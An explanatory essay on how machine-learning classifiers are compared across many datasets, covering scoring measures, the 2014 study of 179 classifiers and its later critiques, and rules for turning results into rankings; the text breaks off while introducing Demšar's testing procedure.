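# Choosing a classifier from benchmark studies: what comparisons across many datasets can and cannot show

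## Background: classifiers, datasets and the table of results

A classifier is a method that learns from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes. It might predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default, which diagnosis a patient has, or which digit from 0 to 9 a scanned image shows. Hundreds of classifiers exist, and theory rarely shows which will predict best on a given dataset, so researchers compare them by experiment. A benchmark study runs several classifiers on several datasets under the same protocol and compares the scores. Such studies grew from comparisons of two or three methods around 1990 to a study of 179 classifiers in 2014, and some are now public leaderboards that their maintainers extend as new methods appear. Most benchmark studies use tabular data, with one row per case, one column per feature (such as income, age or blood pressure) and a column for the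 class.

### From a table of loans to a score

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 past loans. Six of them (invented, like all the figures for this lender) look like this:

| Loan | Income | Years in job | Missed payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000 | 11 | 0 | repaid |
| 2 | 38,000 | 6 | 0 | repaid |
| 3 | 44,000 | 2 | 0 | repaid |
| 4 | 27,000 | 3 | 1 | repaid |
| 5 | 24,000 | 1 | 3 | defaulted |
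| 6 | 61,000 | 1 | 0 | defaulted |

The lender wants to predict the last column from the three before it, for applicants whose outcome nobody knows yet. The lender first divides the loans at random into 600 for training, 200 for tuning and 200 for a held-out test set.

In the first step, training, a simple classifier called a decision tree splits the 600 training loans on whichever column best separates defaulters from repayers (missed payments, perhaps), then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. The result is a trained model, a specific tree with thresholds fitted to this lender's loans. The same classifier trained on a hospital's records would produce a quite different model. Benchmark studies draw their conclusions about classifiers from the scores of trained models.

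The maximum number of levels of splits is a hyperparameter, a setting that the lender fixes before training. With enough levels, the tree can put nearly every training loan in its own group and reproduce the 600 outcomes almost perfectly, including coincidences, which makes it do worse on new applicants. So the lender grows trees of 2, 5 and 20 levels, scores each on the 200 tuning loans and keeps the best depth. When records are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The lender splits the 800 loans outside the test set into ten parts, trains on nine and scores on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, and averages the ten scores.

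The lender runs the chosen tree on the test set only after tuning is finished. The tuning score can't replace the test score, because the lender picked the depth that did well on the tuning loans, and some of that success was luck. Researchers sometimes let test data influence tuning even when they try not to. StatLog, a European project of the early 1990s, ran about 20 classifiers on about 20 datasets. It allowed tuning only on training data, and in its first phase a second, less expert user at another site repeated the procedure. But Michie, Spiegelhalter and Taylor reported in their 1994 book on the project that the settings of one neural network method depended on the test data for some datasets.

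### Accuracy, ROC AUC and log-loss

Many trained models output a probability for each class, and there is more than one way to score it. Say that the six loans above all fell in the test set, and that two trained models gave them these probabilities of default:

| Loan | Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 2 | repaid | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 3 | repaid | 0.20 | 0.04 |
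| 4 | repaid | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | defaulted | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 6 | defaulted | 0.40 | 0.01 |

Accuracy is the share of cases assigned to the right class. With the cut-off at 0.5, Model A predicts repayment for every loan and is right on four of the six (67%). Model B also correctly predicts that loan 5 won't be repaid, so it is right on five (83%).

ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the predictions. For two classes, it equals the chance that a random defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a random repayer, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1. The six loans contain eight pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. Model A orders all eight correctly and scores 1. Model B ranks loan 6, a defaulter, below every repayer, so it gets only four pairs right and scores 0.5.

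Log-loss is the average of −ln *p* over the cases, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true class, so lower is better. It penalizes a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. Model A scores 0.41 and Model B 0.81, and almost all of Model B's loss comes from loan 6, which defaulted after the model gave it a 1% chance of doing so. Log-loss also reflects errors that ROC AUC does not. Halving all of Model A's predicted probabilities of default would raise its log-loss to 0.57 but leave its ROC AUC at 1.

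Model B does better on accuracy, and Model A does better on the other two measures. A lender who only approves or declines applications at a fixed cut-off might choose by accuracy. One who wants to review the riskiest applications first needs a model that ranks them well by risk, and one who sets interest rates by risk needs probabilities that are about right.

Accuracy has two further weaknesses, both visible in StatLog's credit data. First, when one class is rare, a method can be accurate without detecting it. About 5% of customers in the credit management dataset were bad risks, so lending to everyone had an error rate of only about 5%. The best methods reduced this to 2%, but quadratic discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, did no better than lending to everyone. Second, accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. For StatLog's German credit dataset, an independent assessment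 put the cost of lending to a bad risk at five times the cost of turning away a good one. Some studies use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class. Lending to everyone then scores 50%, however rare bad risks are, but the measure still doesn't account for the difference in cost between the two errors.

### The kinds of classifier

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight learned in training, adds the products and a constant to get a number *z*, and converts *z* to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). In its basic form, it can't represent that a short time in a job matters only for applicants with missed payments, unless someone adds a column for that combination.

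A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes where the gap on either side is widest, while allowing some cases to fall on the wrong side. The boundary can curve if the method uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two cases are.

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees both combine many decision trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the rows, considers only a random subset of the columns at each split, and combines the trees' votes. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it; XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used programs for this. Combining trees helps partly because single trees are unstable, meaning that a small change in the training rows can produce a very different tree. Dietterich (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision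 Trees*, credits this explanation to the statistician Leo Breiman.

A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The most recent kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network that its developers have already trained on very many tables. For a new table, it takes the training rows and the cases to classify as input and outputs predictions without changing its weights. The lender's 600 loans would be part of that input.

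### One row per dataset, one column per classifier

A benchmark study repeats the lender's exercise for every pairing of a classifier with a dataset. The output is a table with a row per dataset, a column per classifier and a score in each cell. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, published one small enough to take in at a glance. It compares C4, a leading decision-tree program of the time, with 1R, a program that bases its whole prediction on a single column ("two or more missed payments: default"). Holte trained both on two thirds of each dataset, tested on the remaining third, and averaged over 25 random splits. These are seven of the sixteen rows, with accuracies in per cent and, for comparison, the share of the commonest class:

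| Dataset | Cases | Commonest class | 1R | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 286 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| Hypothyroid | 3,163 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| Iris | 150 | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Soybean | 47 | 36.2 | 81.0 | 97.5 |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |

Different summaries of this table give different impressions of the two programs. C4 was more accurate than 1R on all sixteen datasets, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. More than half of the total gap comes from chess and soybean, and without those two datasets the average falls to 3.1 points. On heart disease, iris and voting, the programs are within half a point of each other. On breast cancer, 1R did slightly worse than always guessing the most common class. C4 is clearly the more accurate program on these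 datasets, but the estimate of how much accuracy a very simple rule gives up depends on whether the average includes chess and soybean.

Later tables are too big to read cell by cell. Olson, La Cava and colleagues (2017), in *PMLB*, ran 13 classifiers on 165 datasets, using more than 5.5 million evaluations to tune them, and displayed the 2,145 results as a grid of colours. A fairly large share of the datasets gave similar scores whatever the method, apparently because the pattern in them was either easy or hard for every method to find. Nearly all 13 did well on one dataset with simple linear relations, and none did well on some simulated genetic datasets in which no single column carries any signal. Such datasets make a study larger but are little help in choosing a classifier. The methods' scores differed on datasets where columns matter only in combination. In one artificial example,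 the class depends on whether the number of ones in a row is odd or even. Gradient boosting could learn this pattern, but naive Bayes, which treats each column separately, could not.

### Where the datasets come from

Few researchers collect their own data for a benchmark study. Fourteen of Holte's sixteen datasets came from what is now the UCI Machine Learning Repository. David Aha, then a PhD student at the University of California, Irvine, set it up as a file archive in 1987. In late 2025 it held 690 datasets, including the iris measurements that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Kaggle, a website best known for its prediction competitions, also hosts datasets that its users upload. As Olson and colleagues complained, files from both sites come in many formats and need considerable preparation before a classifier can run on them.

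OpenML is an open-source platform run largely by academic volunteers. It stores data in a uniform format and defines tasks, each of which specifies a dataset, the column to predict, the evaluation procedure and the exact split into training and test cases. Researchers working separately can therefore score their classifiers on the same test rows. The platform also hosts dataset suites, which are fixed collections used in benchmark studies, such as the 72 tasks of OpenML-CC18. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, reviewed 1,528 papers that cite the platform and found that 1,127 had used its datasets and 194 its suites, while only 27 had uploaded experimental results of their own. OpenML gives access to most of the older public datasets, and the PMLB suite drew on both UCI and Kaggle, so studies that use different suites have often tested on some of the same data.

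### Comparisons before 2001

Because the gap in accuracy between 1R and C4 was small, Holte argued that anyone proposing a complex model should show that it is correspondingly more accurate than a simple rule. This advice depends on the quality of the datasets, so Holte checked how each had been produced. Nine were faithful, or very likely faithful, to real problems, and five had no published history. The other two, chess and soybean, had probably been prepared to make learning easy, and 1R did worst on them. Holte acknowledged that the collection left out hard problems such as predicting protein structure.

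StatLog, with ten times as many methods, found that the ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Cal5, a decision-tree program, came first of 21 on Australian credit applications and 21st of 23 on handwritten digits. The nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the class of the most similar training case, came 15th on the credit data and first on the digits. Michie and colleagues explained that trees did well on credit because a human expert had probably assigned the classes by applying rules to the same columns, and trees are well suited to recovering such rules. Neural networks ranked at or near the top almost everywhere, except where errors had unequal costs, but they took a lot of skill to use.

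*A Comparison of Prediction Accuracy, Complexity, and Training Time* (Lim, Loh and Shih, 2000) compared 33 classifiers on 32 datasets. A statistical method called POLYCLASS had the lowest average error, but its lead over 20 of the others was too small to be statistically significant. Plain logistic regression came second. POLYCLASS often needed hours of training where other methods took seconds, which made it hard to recommend when training time was limited. In the same year, Dietterich compared ways of combining trees and found that boosting did best when the training labels were clean, but bagging (growing each tree on a random resample of the rows, as random forests do) was much better when many labels were wrong.

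By 2000, a lender could have looked up how dozens of methods performed on datasets of Australian credit applications, German postcodes and iris flowers. But the lender needed to know which method to use on its own 1,000 loans, which were not in any of these tables.

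## What "best classifier" can mean: the study of 179 classifiers

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) published a far larger comparison in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* They ran 179 classifiers on 121 datasets and concluded that the random forest was "clearly the best family of classifiers". To the lender, this could mean that random forests have the highest average score, that they come first on more datasets than any other method, that they come close to first on more datasets, or that a random forest is the best choice for the lender's own 1,000 loans. The published figures are enough to check the first three claims but not the fourth, and they do not all favour the random forest.

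### 179 programs, 121 datasets

The researchers did not want their choice of datasets to bias the result, so they started with all 165 classification datasets that the UCI repository listed in March 2013. They dropped 25 that were too large for their programs, 27 in unusual file formats and five for other reasons, then added four of their own about fish egg cells. Some entries contained more than one classification problem, and counting these separately brought the total to 121. The suite includes iris, congressional voting, and the Australian and German credit data from the earlier comparisons. Its datasets range from 10 to 130,064 cases.

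The 179 classifiers belong to 17 families, including random forests (8 classifiers), support vector machines (10) and neural networks (21). Many are different programs for the same method, because the researchers used implementations from R, Weka, C and Matlab. Many of the R programs ran through caret, a package that gives different classifiers a common interface and tunes them automatically.

For a classifier with hyperparameters, the researchers split each dataset into random halves, trained on one half with each candidate setting, and kept the setting with the highest accuracy on the other half. They then ran a four-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset with the chosen setting and entered the average accuracy over the four test sets in a table. Nineteen datasets came with their own test set, which the researchers used instead. The full table has 21,659 cells, and in 449 of them (2.1%)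 the program failed to run, for example because a large dataset exhausted the memory or a small one had too few cases in some class.

### Four answers from one table

These are the results for five of the strongest programs. The last two columns compare each program's accuracy with the highest accuracy any of the 179 reached on the same dataset.

| Program | Mean rank | Mean accuracy (%) | Datasets where first | Datasets with at least 95% of the best accuracy | Average share of the best accuracy (%) |
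|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, parallel version | 32.9 | 82.0 | 12 | 86 | 94.1 |
| Random forest, tuned with caret | 33.1 | 82.3 | 7 | 83 | 93.6 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 36.8 | 81.8 | 13 | 85 | 92.3 |
| Extreme learning machine, Gaussian kernel | 39.6 | 82.0 | 16 | 73 | 90.3 or less |
| C5.0, boosted decision trees | 42.9 | 80.6 | 11 | 74 | 92.5 |

Random forests lead on both mean rank and mean accuracy, but a different version leads on each. The parallel version has the best mean rank (its position among the 179 classifiers on each dataset, averaged over the suite), and the version tuned with caret has the highest mean accuracy. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues attribute the difference between the two to random seeds. Because the study compared so many classifiers, even the best mean rank is only 32.9, which means that about 30 programs did better than the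 overall leader on an average dataset.

A kernel extreme learning machine had the highest accuracy on the most datasets. An extreme learning machine is a neural network with one hidden layer whose incoming weights stay at random values, so training only fits the output weights. The kernel version replaces the random layer with a kernel like that of a support vector machine. It came first on 16 datasets (13.2%), against 12 (9.9%) for the parallel forest and only seven for the forest with the highest mean accuracy. A tie for first counts as a win for every tied program, so the shares of the top twenty programs add up to 133%.

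How often a classifier comes first depends heavily on how many others it is compared with. Wainer (2016), in *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets*, reused most of the same data but compared 14 methods instead of 179 programs. The random forest came first, or tied for first, on 36 of the 115 datasets (31%). This percentage isn't strictly comparable with the one from the 179-program study, because Wainer turned every problem into a two-class one and counted nearly equal scores as ties. But most of the difference probably comes from comparing fewer methods, none of them a near-copy of the random forest.

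Researchers still use the measure. *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets* (2024) credits it to the 2014 study and applies it to more than 30 methods on 300 datasets. Together, fewer than ten methods accounted for the best result on at least 80% of the datasets. *TabSwift* (2026), which introduces a tabular foundation model, reports the measure beside the average rank. In its comparison, different foundation models tend to win on different datasets, so a model with a worse average rank may still be worth combining with the top-ranked one.

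A lender who can accept a small loss of accuracy may care more about how often a classifier comes close to the best. The parallel forest leads on this measure too, reaching 95% of the best accuracy on 86 datasets (71.1%), against 85 for the support vector machine. The kernel extreme learning machine drops to eleventh place with 73, because it missed the 95% mark more often than the forest even though it had the best accuracy on more datasets.

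The meaning of "95% of the best" varies with the dataset. If the best program is right on 60% of cases, another program qualifies with 57%. If the best is right on 99%, a program qualifies with just over 94%, although it makes nearly six times as many errors. Such a program could be a poor choice for a bank that screens for rare defaults. The average share of the best accuracy, 94.1% for the parallel forest, has the same weakness. It also obscures the forest's results on image segmentation, audiology and the 16-case balloons dataset, where it was far below the best program.

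None of these measures identifies the best classifier for a given dataset. Restricting the comparison to more relevant datasets can change which classifier ranks first. The lender's problem has two classes, as do 55 of the 121 datasets. On those 55, a committee of five small neural networks had the best mean rank (36.2), and the parallel forest came fifth (44.2). A support vector machine was most often close to the best, on 43 datasets compared with 38 for the forest.

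In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) tested 12 methods on the 115 two-class datasets, and random forest had the best mean rank. They compared always using random forest with choosing a method for each dataset by cross-validation on its training half. Cross-validation picked random forest in only 28% of cases. On average, the difference in accuracy between the two choices exceeded the amount they regarded as irrelevant by 1.1 percentage points, and they concluded that nobody should skip the selection.

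### Why the best of 179 scores is too high

Several of these measures compare a classifier's accuracy on a dataset with the highest accuracy any of the 179 classifiers reached on it. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues assumed that, with so many classifiers, this maximum was the highest accuracy attainable, though they acknowledged that they could not test this. The maximum averages 86.9% over the suite, 4.9 points above the parallel forest's average, and they attributed any shortfall from it to the classifier's limitations.

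Part of the shortfall is luck. Suppose that 179 classifiers are all equally good, each right on 80% of new cases, and that a dataset has 100 cases on which to test them. Chance alone then spreads their scores around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the classifiers made their errors independently, the highest score would be about 91% on average. Real classifiers tend to get the same cases wrong, which keeps their scores closer together. But even with a correlation of 0.75 between the scores, the highest would average about 85%. Each classifier would reach only about 94% of the best score on average, although none was better than any other. (The numbers are invented, and on larger datasets the effect is smaller.)

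Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, showed this effect on real measurements. They took gene activity data from 62 colon tissues and 102 prostate tissues, some cancerous and some normal, and shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn. For each shuffle, they ran 124 variants of ten classification methods with cross-validation and recorded the lowest error rate. Over 20 shuffles, the median of this lowest error was 31% for the colon data and 41% for the prostate data. The median over all variants was 43% and 52%, respectively. Always guessing the more common class would have given 35% and 49%, so the best variant seemed to have found a pattern where there was none. Much of the bias came from choosing among the methods, and choosing their settings added only moderately to it.

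They also took random subsamples of the data, keeping the true labels. The lowest error stayed at about 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate even when they kept only 60% of the tissues. Having fewer training cases makes each classifier worse, which raises the lowest error, but smaller samples also make the scores noisier, which lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The 2014 suite contains many datasets of this size or smaller, and the yardstick is probably most inflated on those.

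The yardstick can also be too low, if none of the 179 programs suits a dataset. Wainer notes that the researchers left out one strong candidate, R's standard gradient boosting program, because it did not work on problems with more than two classes. It's hard to say how far the two errors offset each other, so I would not read much into 94.1% or 71.1% as absolute figures. Comparisons between two programs are safer, since both are measured against the same yardstick on each dataset. Counts of first places are the least reliable, because if two classifiers have the same average, the one with the more variable scores will come first more often. That may be part of the reason the kernel extreme learning machine came first so often.

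### The objections of 2016

Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, re-examined the published scores and data splits. They objected to how the original researchers had obtained the scores and to the conclusion about random forests.

Wainberg and colleagues' most serious complaint is that the study had no held-out test set for 102 of the 121 datasets. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues chose each classifier's settings by its accuracy on half of the cases and then used all the cases for the four-fold test, so about half of the test cases had already been used to choose the settings. They had argued that this could not bias the result because tuning and testing used different sets. Wainberg and colleagues replied that the sets must not overlap at all, and that the test cases included all the cases used for tuning.

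They did not measure how much this raised the scores, which would have required running the experiment again. Wainer and Cawley measured a stronger version of the same mistake, using the tuning score as the final score. With separate data for tuning and scoring, the mean ranks were 3.4 for random forest, 3.6 for the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and 4.0 for gradient boosting. With the tuning score, gradient boosting came first (3.0), the support vector machine second (3.2) and random forest third (4.0). They suggest that gradient boosting gained because it had one more hyperparameter than the other two, which gave it more chances to fit the tuning data by luck.

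By the same reasoning, the overlap in the 2014 study probably did not help the random forests against the support vector machines. The parallel forest was tuned over four values of one hyperparameter, while the leading support vector machine was tuned over wide ranges of two, with up to 500 combinations if every power of two was tried. A third forest program ranked fifth without any tuning. The overlap is therefore a poor explanation for the forests' high position, though it is a good reason to distrust small differences in the table.

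The four test sets also overlapped, whereas proper cross-validation tests each case exactly once. The smallest dataset, trains, has ten cases, and its test sets were cases 2 and 9, cases 4 and 9, cases 4 and 9 again, and cases 4 and 7. Cases 4 and 9 were each tested three times, cases 2 and 7 once, and the other six never. All classifiers shared the same splits, so this didn't obviously favour any of them, but it made the scores noisier than proper cross-validation would have, which matters for first places and for the yardstick.

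Failed runs caused a different problem. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues left them out when they computed mean accuracy, so each program's average covered a slightly different set of datasets, and a program could raise its average by crashing on a hard one. For the ranks, they replaced each missing result with the average accuracy of all classifiers on that dataset. For the significance tests, they replaced it with 82%, the parallel forest's average over the whole suite. Wainberg and colleagues pointed out that a classifier that failed on every dataset would then look as good as the parallel forest.

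They recomputed the averages for the top eight programs, using only the datasets on which all eight had run:

| Program | Published mean accuracy (%) | Corrected mean accuracy (%) | Datasets failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine, Gaussian kernel | 81.96 | 81.84 | 7 |
| Random forest, tuned with caret | 82.30 | 81.78 | 1 |
| Random forest, no tuning | 81.93 | 81.58 | 1 |
| Random forest, parallel version | 81.96 | 81.32 | 0 |
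| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel (LibSVM) | 81.81 | 81.30 | 2 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel, only cost tuned | 81.43 | 81.17 | 6 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | 81.19 | 81.06 | 6 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel (caret) | 81.04 | 80.82 | 6 |

The kernel extreme learning machine moves to the top by 0.06 points, a lead that Wainberg and colleagues call insignificant. The parallel forest, the only program of the eight that never failed, loses the most. The correction makes the averages comparable, but it also removes any penalty for failing, even though a practitioner whose program crashes has no predictions. It also could not undo the tuning on test cases, since it reuses the same scores.

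The claim about the best family also has problems. It rested partly on the eight random forests having the lowest mean rank of any family (46.7) and all finishing in the top 25, but a family's mean rank depends on which classifiers it includes. The neural networks averaged 73.8, and their worst member, at 126.2, was a network that Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had designed to be faster but less accurate. The rule-based family includes a program that always predicts the most common class. Larger families also tend to have both better and worse extremes because they have more members.

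The stacking family, which came last of the 17, is an even clearer case. Stacking trains one classifier to combine the predictions of others. The family had two members, and in the one called simply Stacking, the classifier being combined and the combiner were both the program that always predicts the most common class. Both members scored 49.3%, against 49.2% for that program alone. The lender therefore can't use their low ranking to judge stacking with sensible components.

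Another argument was that three of the top five programs were random forests. All three run R's randomForest package, but they differ in the wrapper around it and in how they set one hyperparameter, the number of columns that each split may consider. The parallel version tries 2, 4, 6 and 8, the caret version tries values from 2 to 29, and the third always uses the square root of the number of columns. A reviewer of the 2014 paper, who maintained the caret package, discussed the parallel version in the Applied Predictive Modeling blog post *Some Thoughts on "Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers"*. He found it hard to believe that this version had any advantage, since it only divides the forest among processor cores. If the three programs count as one, the top five contain one random forest and two support vector machines.

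In a direct comparison with the best support vector machine, the parallel forest was more accurate on 56 datasets and less accurate on 55. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues reported ten ties, but the support vector machine had failed on two of those datasets, so there were eight. They argued that the forest was still ahead because its leads added up to 193.8 percentage points and its deficits to 139.8. Wainberg and colleagues found that these totals were for the other forest, which was tuned with caret. For the parallel forest, the leads add up to 220.4 points and the deficits to 219.6, an average advantage of 0.007 percentage points over the 119 datasets that both programs completed.

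The original study's test had already found no significant difference between the two (*p* = 0.83, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). Wainberg and colleagues criticized that test because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and these were not. A test without that assumption gave *p* = 0.8, and gave the same value for the forest tuned with caret, whose lead looks larger. Of the nine programs ranked just below the parallel forest, only C5.0 and the committee of neural networks were significantly worse than it.

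### What survives

Wainer's experiment is the best check on the 2014 results because it uses most of the same data and corrects the protocol. He split each dataset in half, tuned and trained on one half, tested on the other, and then swapped them. He also limited the tuning of each method to about 24 rounds of training, so that none would benefit from a much larger search, and he included gradient boosting. The three leaders were random forest (mean rank 3.04 of 14), the support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel (3.36) and gradient boosting (3.41). They did not differ significantly from one another, but all three were significantly better than the neural network in fourth place (4.88).

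Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, so Wainer also asked whether the differences were too small to matter. When a good classifier was trained and tested on one half of a dataset and then on the other, its error rate typically changed by 1.12 points, and he treated anything smaller as irrelevant. The eight programs in the corrected table span 1.02 points, which is less than this threshold. His statistical model gave an 83% probability that the average difference between random forest and the support vector machine was below the threshold, and a 74% probability for random forest and gradient boosting. The threshold is high for anyone who makes millions of predictions, and Wainer says that it depends on the problem.

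Wainer turned the 65 datasets with more than two classes into two-class problems by sorting the classes by name and assigning them alternately to two groups. Nobody would want to predict these groupings, so the 65 problems are less realistic than the originals. His results still confirm that the same methods do well under a cleaner protocol.

Some differences in the 2014 table are too large to be plausibly explained by the overlap between tuning and test cases or by a few failed runs. Holte's 1R program, one of the 179 classifiers, averaged 63.3%. J48, a decision-tree program descended from the C4 that Holte used, averaged 76.2%. That gap of 13 points is more than twice the 5.7 that Holte found on his sixteen datasets. J48 was about six points behind the leading random forests.

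The study gives evidence for a group of strong methods but does not establish which of them is best. The group includes random forests, support vector machines with Gaussian or polynomial kernels, and kernel extreme learning machines, with boosted trees and small committees of neural networks close behind. Wainer's results put gradient boosting in the same group.

The 2014 study also doesn't settle which methods belong outside the top group. Rotation forest, which grows each tree on new columns made by combining the original ones, ranked 15th. It ran with its default of ten trees, while the leading random forests had 500, so a lender who dropped it because of its rank would have been relying on an unequal comparison. In *Is rotation forest the best classifier for problems with continuous features?*, Bagnall, Flynn and colleagues (2018) tested it again with more trees and a proper test set.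 They cut the 121 datasets to 39 by removing toy problems, near-duplicates, and any data with missing values or categorical columns. On these and two other collections, rotation forest was significantly more accurate on average than random forest, support vector machines, neural networks and XGBoost. The result applies only to datasets whose columns are all numerical, and Bagnall and colleagues stress that rotation forest was better on average, not on every problem.

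## How many results become one ranking

To rank classifiers over many datasets, researchers need a rule for combining the results, and the common rules can disagree about the winner. In the 2014 study, a random forest had the best mean rank, but a kernel extreme learning machine had the most first places in the same table of scores. Researchers also need a test of whether the winner's lead is more than luck. Under the test that became standard, whether two classifiers count as different can depend on which other classifiers are in the study.

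### Six rules applied to one table

Suppose that two classifiers, A and B, have these accuracies (invented) on five datasets, in per cent. C and D join the comparison later.

| Dataset | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 73 | 72 |
| 3 | 91 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| 4 | 70 | 75 | 73 | 72 |
| 5 | 80 | 85 | 83 | 82 |

A beats B three times by one point, and B beats A twice by five points.

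The simplest rule is to rank classifiers by mean score, which puts B ahead by 81.0 to 79.6. The mean reflects the size of every gap, but it counts a point of accuracy the same on every dataset. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, doubts that scores on unrelated problems are comparable in this way. He adds that one excellent result can make up for poor results on most other datasets.

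A has the better mean rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Ranks avoid the problem of comparing scores across datasets by ignoring the size of the gaps, so A's five-point losses count against it no more than losses of 0.01 points would.

The win rate is the share of pairwise contests that a classifier wins, with each dataset counting as one contest per opponent. A's win rate is 60%. The Borda count, which comes from the theory of elections, gives a classifier no points for finishing last on a dataset and one point for each place above last. A has three points and B has two. Neither rule accounts for the size of the gaps.

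The Bradley-Terry model gives each classifier a positive strength α and sets the probability that A beats B to α_A / (α_A + α_B). Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Here A's strength comes out 1.5 times B's. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same idea on another scale. If the ratings are *R*_A and *R*_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

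A's record of three wins to two gives it a lead of 70 Elo points. A lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for every loss, or a win rate of about 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a leaderboard has to fix one rating arbitrarily. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a public leaderboard with 51 datasets, set the rating of a random forest with default settings to 1000. Elo also ignores the size of wins. A classifier that beats another by 0.01 points on ten datasets out of eleven leads it by 400 Elo points.

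TabArena's second measure, improvability, does depend on size. It is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the error of the method in question:

improvability = (error − lowest error) / error × 100%.

On dataset 5, A is wrong on 20% of cases and B on 15%, so A's improvability is 25% and B's is zero. Average improvability over the five datasets is 8.3% for A and 3.8% for B, where lower is better. Improvability doesn't reflect the absolute size of error rates, so a cut from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as a cut from 40% to 20%. It also compares each method with the best observed result, which luck makes look better than it should when many methods compete. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a tabular foundation model, uses both Elo and improvability.

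Two more classifiers, C and D, rank between B and A on the two datasets where B wins and below both on the other three.

| Rule | A and B alone | With C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | B leads, 81.0 to 79.6 | B leads, 81.0 to 79.6 |
| Mean rank | A leads, 1.4 to 1.6 | B leads, 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Win rate | A leads, 60% to 40% | B leads, 80% to 60% |
| Borda count | A leads, 3 to 2 | B leads, 12 to 9 |
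| Elo | A leads by 70 | B leads by about 135 |
| Improvability | B leads, 3.8% to 8.3% | B leads, 3.8% to 8.3% |

B now leads on all six rules, having overtaken A on four of them, although neither classifier has changed. A drops to fourth place when it loses to B, while B still drops only to second when it loses to A. The Elo ratings now imply that B has a 69% chance of beating A, although B won only two of their five contests. The Elo model gives each classifier a single strength, so B's perfect record against C and D raises its predicted chance against A. Improvability stays the same only because C and D are never the best on any dataset.

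Mean rank, win rate, Borda count and Bradley-Terry (and so Elo) always produce the same order if every classifier has a result on every dataset. The first three are the same quantity on different scales. The Bradley-Terry fit makes each classifier's expected number of wins equal its actual number, so a classifier with more wins always gets a higher strength. A lead on all four therefore counts as only one piece of evidence. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, found nearly identical orders for Elo, mean rank and win rate on TabArena's results.

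The 2014 ranking also depended on which programs were included. The parallel random forest and the best support vector machine each beat the other on almost the same number of datasets, yet their mean ranks were nearly four places apart. Nearly all of that gap comes from the number of other programs that placed between them.

### Consistency against occasional brilliance

Tschalzev and colleagues tested what these rules favor by adding imaginary methods to TabArena's results for 27 real ones. A method that came sixth on every dataset could top the leaderboard on both Elo and mean rank. One that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five measures. Its last places greatly worsen its average. Among 28 methods, coming first on 60% of datasets and last on 40% gives a mean rank of 11.8. The fifth measure, harmonic mean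 rank, was the exception because it averages the reciprocals of the ranks and inverts the result, which gives first places much more weight.

They also count the datasets on which a method is "irreplaceable", meaning it has the lowest error and is significantly better than every other method. Nine of the 27 methods were irreplaceable on at least one dataset. RealMLP, a neural network, was not one of them, and it matched the best method on only two datasets. It ranked well mainly because it rarely did badly. CatBoost did badly on many datasets but was irreplaceable on some. A lender who will run only one method is better off with a consistent one like RealMLP, while one who can try several has a reason to include CatBoost. Erickson and colleagues give a similar warning about their own leaderboard, where an ensemble of all the methods did better than any single one.

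The counts are less certain than the word "irreplaceable" suggests. Tschalzev and colleagues tested each difference on 9 or 30 train-test splits of the same dataset. These splits share many training rows, so they are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent can overstate how reliable a difference is.

### Demšar's procedure

When Demšar reviewed papers from five machine learning conferences held from 1999 to 2003, he found no agreed way to test differences over many datasets. Many authors ran a separate *t*-test for each pair of classifiers. Seven classifiers form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear significantly different by chance at the usual 5% level.

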